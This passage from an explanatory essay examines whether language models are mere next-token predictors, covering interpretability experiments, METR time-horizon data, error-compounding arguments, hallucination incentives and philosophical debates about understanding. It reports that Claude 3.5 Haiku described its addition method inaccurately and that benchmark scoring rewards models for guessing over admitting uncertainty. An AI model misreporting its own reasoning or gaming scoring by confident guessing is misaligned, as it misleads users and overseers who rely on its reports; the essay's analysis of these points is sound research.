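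J = average of ∂(final-layer activation at this or a later token) / ∂(middle-layer activation at this token)

Multiplying a middle-layer activation by J, and then by the matrix that produces the model's raw scores, gives a ranked list of words. Averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce. The researchers can also swap one word for another inside the activation without changing the rest.

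Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 similar two-step questions, swapping the intermediate step changed the top answer to the one matching the swap 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers.

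The rhyme result also held up under the new method. After a first line ending in "night", Sonnet 4.5 was going to finish its couplet with "coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" in the activations at every token changed the ending to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

Some of these swaps have a less interesting explanation. Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond, and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote *What's the Plan?*, considers how a model might name the capital of the country that makes champagne. It could go from champagne to France and then to Paris. Or champagne could suggest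 something generally French, which combines with "capital city" to give Paris in one step. In the second case, swapping in another country would work only because the swap also carries some information about that country's capital.

The Anthropic researchers checked for this by comparing swaps of the middle step with swaps of the answer. The middle-step swap took effect about 17% earlier in the stack of layers, as we would expect if the model works out the country first. Nanda reproduced the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and thinks the one-step explanation is unlikely. But on some of the prompts he examined in Qwen, the two kinds of swap worked about equally well, so the model doesn't need two steps for every two-step question.

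The researchers also found that these word-like representations matter for some tasks and not for others. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. In a separate test, on lines just over 40 characters long, they swapped counts in the forties for the corresponding counts in the sixties.

| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
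| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| State how long the line is | 46 | 65 |
| Continue the text, breaking lines at the right width | Correct width | Same width |

The same pattern held across eight passages for language and eleven for line length. In the line-breaking task, the lens showed no numbers. The earlier study had found a count, so the model must hold it in a form that the lens does not detect. The count appears in word-like form only when the question requires it.

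The researchers next suppressed the ten strongest word-like representations at each token, except those for words the model was about to produce. Under the strongest suppression, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its predictions of ordinary text also changed little at most positions. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

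This partly supports the autocomplete view. Much of fluent writing, including choosing grammatical and plausible next words, continues with little help from the representations that support multi-step reasoning. But the line-break calculation is also part of this automatic processing, and it is much more complex than looking up word pairs in a table.

The researchers compare these representations to the "global workspace" that, in one theory, makes information available to conscious thought in the brain. Nanda accepts that the models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but takes no strong position on the comparison. The evidence about next-token prediction does not depend on this comparison.

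### How much the methods miss

The published examples are ones where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their traces gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model doesn't match the original exactly, so each trace includes error terms that nobody can interpret. The traces also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model uses some earlier tokens more than others. The researchers therefore rely most on interventions that change the original model's output.

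The Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and people can't make sense of some of the lists it produces. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the model relates the three.

Asking the model how it reached an answer does not fill these gaps. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, the method taught in school. It had learned in training to add and, separately, to write the kind of explanation people give. A chatbot's statement that it merely predicts words, or that it thinks, is also poor evidence of what happens inside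 it.

### Are these still word statistics?

The addition example contains something like a lookup table, but this does little to support the autocomplete view, because the entries are sums of digits and the model uses them far outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found the same "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature active when the model predicted the publication year in an academic citation. The journal's volume was 36 and its numbering implied a start around 1959, so the year was 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year became 1998, an error that statistics about which words appear near each other would not produce.

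The models also share representations between languages that have few words in common. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and 20 of the 27 features in the shared part of the calculation were active in all three. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt. The model switched to a synonym in each language, but the swap worked only at several times the features' normal strength.

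The models researchers have examined contain more than surface word statistics. Each of the main results involves something absent from the text, such as a state, a rhyme, a count or a last digit, and in most of them researchers altered it and got the output they had predicted. The networks learned these mechanisms largely from statistical patterns in text, but it doesn't follow that they can only repeat associations between words.

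Researchers have traced few mechanisms like these, so the studies don't show how much of a model's everyday output depends on them. They also don't settle whether a model understands anything, which depends partly on what "understanding" means. In the invited commentary, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study consciousness and moral status in AI conclude that the 2026 results count strongly against the "stochastic parrot" description. The four remain highly uncertain whether the models have any experience.

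## What limits does next-token prediction leave?

The mechanisms researchers have found inside models don't show how far next-token prediction can go. Some critics argue that long answers must fail because a model can't take back a token it has written. Others blame the training objective, which rewards a model for matching text. A more recent argument is that the tests developers use to compare models are partly to blame. Each fault would need a different remedy, so it matters which one causes a given failure.

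### Do errors compound?

The best-known argument comes from Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made it. His target is autoregressive generation, the loop in which each token a model writes becomes part of its input. Suppose every token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) gave the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct:

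P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

| Length of answer | Error rate 1% per token | Error rate 0.1% per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.004% | 37% |
| 10,000 tokens | practically zero | 0.005% |

LeCun concluded that these models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He made the same argument at New York University in September 2025, according to the trade site PPC Land.

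The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on its assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

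A constant error rate is unrealistic because most tokens are easy, like the second half of a familiar name. Errors also tend to cluster. A model that misreads a question may get everything after it wrong, so one answer contains many errors and more of the other answers contain none.

The assumption about recovery matters most. A model can't delete a token, but it can write "The capital of Australia is Sydney. No, that is wrong, it is Canberra." Miranda suggests modelling this with two states, on track and off track. If the chance of going off track at each token is e, and the chance of getting back is r, then in a long text the probability of being on track settles at

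r / (e + r)

With e at 1% and r at 10%, that is 91%, even after a million tokens. Even a modest chance of recovery therefore prevents the exponential collapse. Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to real success rates but reports no results.

### What time horizons show

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has data that partly test the argument. It gives AI agents well-specified tasks, mostly in software, and compares their success with the time a skilled person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed 80% of the time. Neither horizon measures how long the agent itself works.

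| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's January update (2026), which predates a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. The Opus 4.6 value comes from METR's March post (2026) on how statistical choices affect the results. The Mythos Preview value comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* and has a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

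These numbers are hard to reconcile with a noticeable rate of fatal errors. Suppose an agent writes 50,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time. Under LeCun's formula, its error rate would be ln 2/50,000, or about one token in 72,000. Either the models almost never make serious mistakes, or they recover from them. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

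How success falls with task length is a finer test. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that METR's early data fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a task takes a human. This is LeCun's curve with minutes in place of tokens, and on it the 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 should therefore have an 80% horizon of 3 hours 51 minutes, but METR's estimate was a little over an hour. For Mythos Preview, the constant rate would predict at least 5 hours, while Blockchain News, a weaker source, gives 3 hours 6 minutes.

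Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate of every model falls as a task continues. Hamilton's curve can be written as

P(success) = 2^−(t/h)^k

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k describes how the failure rate changes. A constant rate means k = 1, but Hamilton's estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6. The difference is large for very long tasks:

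| Task length | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% |

So the agents do better on long tasks, and worse on short ones, than they would if errors compounded at a constant rate. METR also found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, and its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. The ratio between the two horizons is then much closer to what we would expect from a constant error rate, so how success falls with task length is less certain than the growth in the horizons.

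The failure rate could fall even without recovery if some tasks suit a model and others don't, because the attempts still going after an hour would mostly be on tasks that suit it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides good evidence for this. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If failures were random slips with a 50% chance per attempt, six attempts at a task would all succeed less than 2% of the time. Most failures therefore depend on the task, whereas LeCun treats them as random slips along the way.

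METR's agents can also run their code and see error messages, which exposes mistakes that a model writing in one pass might miss. The compounding formula may better describe a long answer written without such checks. This limit comes from one-way generation, and newer models still show it in a weaker form, since their success rate falls as tasks get longer. How weak it is at high reliability is unknown, because Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well but give estimates of the 99% horizon that differ by a factor of 20.

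### What a next-token predictor can compute

In one sense, no problem is beyond a perfect next-token predictor. The probability of any text is the probability of its first token, times that of its second token given the first, and so on, so a perfect predictor could reproduce any distribution of text. The difficulty is that a single prediction may need a lot of computation.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program that could write in any order would choose the primes, multiply them and put the product at the front. A model that writes from left to right starts with the product and has to factor it. Computer scientists believe that no ordinary program can factor large enough numbers in a reasonable time. This limit comes from generating text in one direction, and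 no amount of training would remove it.

For many other problems, writing out the intermediate steps is enough. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, asks whether these models are "glorified" autocomplete and shows how much even a simple predictor can compute when it works in steps. His predictor is linear. With two possible tokens, 0 and 1, it multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and writes 1 if the total reaches a threshold.

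A linear rule, which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, can't even decide whether exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. The sums for (0, 1) and (1, 0) would both have to reach the threshold, and the sums for (0, 0) and (1, 1) would both have to fall below it, but the two pairs of sums have the same total. Two linear rules are enough if the predictor can write one extra token, c, before the answer. The first sets c to 1 if a + b is at least 2, and the second sets the answer to 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 1.

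| a | b | Extra token c | a + b − 2c | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both steps are linear. Feeding each token back into the model lets them together solve a problem that neither could solve alone.

Malach extends the idea to whole computations. He proves that for any function a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute efficiently, there is a set of worked examples from which a linear next-token predictor learns to approximate it. The number of steps in each example grows only polynomially with the machine's running time. He also trained a small network without attention layers on written-out multiplications of four-digit numbers. It got 96.9% of new problems exactly right, compared with the 5.3% he quotes for GPT-4 from an earlier paper.

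The theorem depends on the learner seeing intermediate tokens during training, and Malach calls the number it needs the length complexity. Somebody must supply those steps, and his multiplication data spelled out every stage of the method in a specially designed set of tokens. The result therefore refutes the claim that next-token prediction can't carry out general computation, but it doesn't show that training on ordinary text will teach any particular computation. Developers have since tried to address this limit with methods such as post-training on worked solutions and rewarding right answers.

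### Does good next-token prediction give good long passages?

Cao and Vempala's theorem, from December 2025, is about how well a model matches a body of text. It shows that, under certain conditions, reducing the next-token loss also prevents passages that go wrong over a few hundred tokens, which a model could in principle write even if it predicted single tokens well.

Their proof uses a distinguisher, a program that reads a passage of k tokens and tries to tell the model's writing from the training text. It might check whether brackets match or whether a sum is right. Its advantage is the difference between how often it flags the model's passages and how often it flags real ones. Cao and Vempala show that any distinguisher with advantage α can be used to build a slightly larger model whose next-token loss is lower by at least

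α² / 4k

If making the model slightly larger no longer reduces the loss by that amount, then no distinguisher of that size and advantage can exist, because it could have been used to achieve that reduction. This argument doesn't require anyone to search for distinguishers or know what they might check. For passages of 100 tokens and an advantage of 0.1, the threshold is 0.000025 nats per token, so very small gains in next-token loss can correspond to noticeable differences in whole passages.

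The model size needed depends on the length of the passage and the distinguisher's size and advantage, but not on the length of the document. Cao and Vempala present this as an answer to the problem of accumulated error. The answer is only partial, because the definition tests each passage as a continuation of genuine text, while a model partway through a long output may be continuing thousands of tokens of its own.

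The proof covers recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers in current products. It also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss at each size, and the resulting model's running time may grow exponentially with k.

### A task where training teaches a shortcut

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that the way pretraining presents text can prevent a model from learning to plan. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, never from its own. The paper distinguishes this method, known as teacher forcing, from the generation loop, in which the model continues from its own output. In the case it describes, training with teacher forcing does not find the lowest loss.

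Their task uses a star-shaped map with several arms leading out from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of links, the starting point and a goal at the end of one arm, and it has to write the route. Here is a small case:

- Links: 40→8, 5→12, 12→31, 5→40
- Start: 5
- Goal: 8
- Correct route: 5, 40, 8

Working backwards makes this easy, because only 40 leads to 8 and only 5 leads to 40. But in training, when the model has to predict the 8, its input already contains the correct "5, 40", so it only needs to look up the link that starts at 40. On longer arms, this shortcut works for every point except the first one after the start, which requires looking ahead. The model learns the shortcut quickly, and after that, predicting the other points no longer trains it to look ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic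 but was reading its trainer's reactions.

The researchers trained small transformers, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a different kind of network, on 200,000 examples. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new maps of the same shape they did no better than picking an arm at random, which is correct about 20% of the time with five arms. When the researchers placed a model on a random arm, it followed that arm to the end nearly every time, whether or not the goal was there.

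Two changes to the training support this explanation. Even models trained from scratch could learn the task when they had to write the route backwards. Models that had to predict the whole route at once, with the correct earlier tokens hidden, succeeded on some of the easier maps but usually failed to fit even the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) calls the second method inconsistent but still counts it as further evidence against teacher forcing.

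This limit comes from the training objective. Accumulated errors don't cause it, because the model goes wrong at the first choice. The limit is consistent with Cao and Vempala's theorem. A simple program can check whether a route reaches the goal, so a model with a lower loss must exist, but ordinary training didn't produce it.

It is less clear how much the result applies to large models. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest, but did not test, that training on novels could have a similar effect. In a story that presents a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that draws on both, the writer has to settle the backstory first. They expect a model to learn the resolution easily from the text before it, but not to learn to plan the backstory in advance, so its plots would be contrived. However, the rhyming experiments in the previous section show that ordinary next-token training teaches some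 models to prepare for a later word. The map task also doesn't let the model write out intermediate steps. Malach's point about such steps applies here, because a model that can write notes before answering can trace the route backwards and then copy it out in the right order.

*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) also discusses exposure bias, another effect of teacher forcing. A model that has only continued correct text gets no practice at continuing its own mistakes. This gives LeCun's assumption about recovery some basis, at least for base models. Reinforcement learning provides that practice, because the model trains on its own writing.

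### Likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that if next-token training shapes a model's behaviour, the model should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood ought to be irrelevant. They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

One test used shift ciphers, which replace every letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. Decoding is mechanical, and a nonsense sentence takes exactly as many steps as a sensible one. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Other tests varied how common the task or the input was:

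| Task for GPT-4 | What varied | More likely version | Less likely version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The variant of the rules | 42% | 23% |
| Encode with a 13-letter shift | The input | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4 sometimes failed at rare versions of tasks it could do in their common form. McCoy and colleagues encoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, which is common online, and GPT-4 decoded it perfectly. When they used a shift of 12, which is over a hundred times rarer, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

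A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the encoded letters favour the right word over another by 20 to 1, but the other word is 50 times more common in that position. A model that combines these ratios will favour the wrong word by 2.5 to 1. This method suits ordinary prediction, where the evidence is uncertain, but it causes errors in a cipher because the letters alone should determine the word.

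These results are for 2023 models. In 2024 the same researchers tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, and it did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate when the answer was likely, and it needed less reasoning to reach it. The limit therefore seems to come from the training objective, and training for reasoning had reduced it but not removed it. Models have developed for two more years since then, so o1 is a poor guide to how large the effect is now. An agent that can run code can also avoid the problem by writing a short program to decode the cipher.

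### Why models make up facts

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement, such as an invented birthday or court case. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Zhang and Vempala, 2025) gives the fullest account of what causes hallucinations. It argues that pretraining produces them and that the way developers test models makes them persist.

The pretraining part concerns facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell because spelling is regular and every page is full of examples, but a person's name doesn't reveal their birthday. After the words "Her birthday is", the training text almost always contains a date and almost never "unknown to me". A base model that has not seen this person's birthday can do no better than spread its probability over every day of the year. Sampling then produces an ordinary sentence with a date that is wrong about 364 times in 365.

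Kalai and his colleagues estimate how often this happens from the number of facts that appear only once in the training text. A birdwatcher who has seen many species just once has probably missed many others, and rare facts work the same way. If 20% of birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The training objective leads to these errors because a model that avoided dates it wasn't sure of would match its training text less well.

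Post-training could correct this by teaching a model to say that it doesn't know. But according to Kalai and his colleagues, most of the tests that developers compete on discourage that answer, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of its answer can expect 0.2 points from guessing and none from admitting uncertainty, so it should always guess.

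"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests announce a confidence threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A guess at 20% confidence then has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, and the expected score reaches zero only when the model is 75% sure.

OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

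| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Under the usual scoring, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, o4-mini does slightly better than the newer model. If one point were deducted for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4. The newer model had hardly any more knowledge, but it gave about a third as many wrong answers because it declined to answer so often. It still got a quarter of the questions wrong.

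Training can also create the same incentive directly, because the 1-or-0 rewards common in reinforcement learning give a lucky guess a higher score than an honest refusal. "Autocomplete" is a fair explanation of why a base model invents a birthday. But when a finished product invents one, part of the explanation is that its developers rewarded right answers and did not penalise wrong ones.

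## Does predicting tokens rule out understanding?

A model that invents a birthday seems to have no grasp of what its words mean. Many people who call these models autocomplete go further and say that such a system could never understand anything, however well it performed. Written out, their argument is:

1. A large language model only predicts tokens.
2. Nothing that only predicts tokens can understand.
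3. Therefore, a large language model does not understand.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but people usually state the premise that the model only predicts tokens and leave out the premise that prediction can't involve understanding. The word "only" makes the omission easy to miss. If it means that every output is a next-token prediction, the first premise is roughly true, but nobody has yet given a reason to think that such predictions can't involve understanding. If it means that nothing like understanding happens while the model predicts, the argument is circular. Tyler Austin Harper's essay in *The Atlantic* depends on the same unstated premise.

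*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to argue that predicting tokens rules out understanding. Some critics hold that prediction already explains everything a model does, which leaves nothing for understanding to explain. Others hold that a system trained to predict tokens can't understand, whatever it does.

"Understand" is ambiguous too. It can mean competence, the ability to use information correctly in new cases as well as familiar ones. It can mean connecting words with the things they refer to, such as "coconut" with coconuts, which philosophers call grounded meaning. It can also mean the conscious experience of something making sense. Even people can have one of these without another. Someone blind from birth can use the word "scarlet" correctly in most conversations without ever having seen the colour.

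### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known case for the missing premise. It argues that a system can't, even in principle, learn meaning from form alone. Form is the text itself, and the paper defines meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate.

In their thought experiment, two people, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is extremely good at finding patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

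The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus can praise the idea because B used to respond to A's inventions that way, even though it doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are. Then a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and asks how to use them in self-defence. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

The argument behind the story is that meaning connects words to something outside them, and text contains only the words, so no amount of skill at finding patterns in text will reveal the connection.

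The bear example supports this argument less than it seems to. The octopus fails partly because A and B never discussed bears, and a person who had never heard of bears would struggle too. A current chatbot has learned from many accounts of bear attacks and would probably give A usable advice. If the octopus had read the same accounts and saved A's life, Bender and Koller would have to say that it still didn't know what "bear" means. They could no longer cite a failed conversation as evidence, and would have to rely on the principle that relations among words don't connect any of those words to the world.

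The principle that meaning cannot be learned from form alone is harder to dismiss. Text can carry a lot of the structure of what it describes, and a small model trained on Othello moves learned to track the state of the board from lists of moves alone. But it could not have learned from those lists that the squares belonged to a physical board, so the example shows only that form can convey some of the meaning.

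People also apply the argument to systems it doesn't cover. *Climbing towards NLU* defines a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. Many current chatbots also learn from images, from people's ratings and from whether their code passes its tests. This may or may not be the right kind of contact with the world, but an argument about systems trained only to predict text can't settle that.

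### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender and three co-authors, 2021) repeats the argument about form and explains why readers are easily persuaded that a model understands. People interpret language by picturing the speaker and what the speaker intends, even when there is no speaker, so coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes this description but considers today's models "surely more" than that.

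"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) makes three claims about the text a language model produces: there is no intention to communicate behind it, no model of the world, and no model of what the reader is thinking. Its reason is that the training data gave the model no experience of exchanging thoughts with anyone.

This reason supports some of the three claims better than others. A system can learn about something without taking part in it, as a historian can learn about a war. Researchers can test whether a network contains a model of some part of the world, and the interpretability experiments have found a few small ones. As for the reader, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues point out that training on human preferences rewards a model for anticipating what people want, so it has plausibly learned something about their minds. The claim about communicative intent holds up best,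 because none of this evidence shows that a model intends to communicate.

In *Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026), Bender argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and she classes language models among "synthetic media generating machines". In her view, marketers group protein folding, chess, translation and chatbots together to suggest that one flexible system does all of them, when they are separate systems built for separate purposes. Her warning about the label is fair, but it fits language models poorly, since a single model can translate, answer questions and play chess. Bender also objects that "intelligence" has no workable definition. If she is right, it is as hard to deny that a model is intelligent as to assert it. Neither objection supplies the missing premise that predicting tokens rules out understanding.

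### Keeping the mechanism in view

In the influential paper *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London recommends remembering what a model does before saying that it "knows" or "believes" something. Suppose someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model adds "Neil Armstrong". In an important sense, Shanahan argues, the person has asked which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. The same is true when someone types "Twinkle twinkle" and the model adds "little star". The model does the same job in both cases, although to us one answer states a fact about the world and the other completes a nursery rhyme.

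Shanahan therefore distinguishes between knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" and knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. On his view, a model contains knowledge as an encyclopedia does, without believing any of it, because belief requires being able to check a claim against the world and revise it. He thinks post-training changes little, because the model still produces likely words, only now ones that people would approve of.

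Shanahan's redescription is accurate, but it excludes less than it seems to. Take the text "3,847 × 2,916 =". In correct arithmetic, the likely continuation is 11,217,852. A model that has never seen this calculation can predict that reliably only by doing something equivalent to multiplication, so asking what comes next is also asking for the product. Shanahan himself finds reasoning a harder case than belief. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky. That inference requires no contact with squirgles, so a model's lack of contact with the world can't show that it doesn't reason.

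In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says his concern is when "belief" is an appropriate word. Some readers had taken him to mean that a chatbot can't have beliefs because it is just a next-token predictor, a reading he rejects. The word applies most naturally when, for example, someone asks whether a pot is full of water and another person goes to look and reports back. A simple chatbot can't go and look, but Shanahan thinks the word becomes more appropriate as developers add vision, tools such as web access and code execution, and eventually bodies.

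By that standard, the case for talking about belief is stronger now than it was in 2022. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and revises its diagnosis is doing something like what the person with the pot does, though in a much narrower setting. The beliefs, if that is the right word, would belong to the model and its harness together, since the model alone can't run programs.

### Why stop at tokens?

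A computer running a language model multiplies and adds numbers. If this lower-level description showed that nothing more was going on, a critic could say that the model only crunches numbers and doesn't predict words at all. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue that nobody says this because developers adjusted the numbers to make the model good at predicting tokens, which makes it a token predictor. But developers then adjust the numbers further so that the model answers questions and gives advice, so by the same reasoning it is also a question answerer and an adviser.

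They compare this with the history of Play-Doh, which was originally a wallpaper cleaner. Children began playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. The makers of WD-40, by contrast, designed it to drive water out of machine parts. Many people now use it as a lubricant, but there is little sign that the company has reworked the formula for that purpose. On this account, WD-40 is still just a water displacer, because a new use changes a product's function only when the maker redesigns the product to suit it.

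This is a good reply to the claim that a finished chatbot "only" predicts tokens. However, it doesn't dispute that a base model is a mere token predictor, or show that a system that answers questions understands its answers. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber leave open whether such a system understands, but they do address the missing premise that a next-word predictor must be insensitive to meaning. They say this isn't obvious, and that a prediction mechanism could in principle use meaning.

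Their other argument is weaker. They say that next-token prediction alone can't explain why a model trained to talk about baseball can answer questions about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not about how to whisk an egg. A critic can reply that the training text explains the difference.

### Does prediction explain everything?

According to Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, the claim that token prediction leaves nothing for understanding to explain depends on the assumptions that the two explanations compete and that the one in terms of tokens is better.

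Mechanical and mental descriptions of the same behaviour are often compatible. A full account of the nerve signals that moved someone's hand towards a cup doesn't rule out that the person wanted a drink. Similarly, completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction task and a reasoning task.

Explaining a model's answers as token prediction is simpler, but it gives little basis for predicting what the model will do. Psychologists use the Sally-Anne task to test whether children can keep track of what other people believe. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look when she returns. A model might answer correctly because it can track beliefs, in which case it should also handle quite different stories. Or it might have matched a familiar piece of text, in which case small changes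 to the story should lead it to wrong answers. Researchers can test both explanations, but "it predicts tokens" is consistent with either result.

### What shaped a system and what it does

In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) object that people who call a model "just" a next-token predictor often fail to say which capacity it lacks. They argue that the same reasoning would make humans "just next-child producers", because evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants. People can nevertheless think, so a simple objective doesn't always produce a simple system.

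Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that critics who call a model a mere token predictor confuse the process that shaped it with what it now does. He compares models with people. Evolution shaped the human genome, and learning then shapes each brain. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting what it will sense next and correcting its errors. In Alexander's comparison, AI companies correspond to evolution, and next-token prediction corresponds to sensory prediction. A child might learn addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But people doing a sum think about steps such as carrying the one, not about their next sensation or about having children.

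The comparison is imperfect. Alexander admits that comparing reproduction with token prediction mixes up two of his levels, and he puts off discussing the difference between tokens and sense data. Hussain and colleagues note that our ancestors' environment may have been richer than online text, and that competition for resources may have encouraged the development of thinking. As Shanahan's pot example suggests, people can also act to find something out, while a model in pretraining receives the same text whatever it predicts. Predictive coding is still a theory, and the brain may also learn in other ways.

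Despite these differences from language models, humans are a counterexample to the general rule that a simple objective can't produce a thinking system, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. But the comparison can't show that models think. A critic can also defend a narrower rule, that predicting text in particular is not enough, which is close to Bender and Koller's position. Hussain and colleagues explicitly exempt that position from their complaint because it gives a substantive reason.

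### Accepting the label

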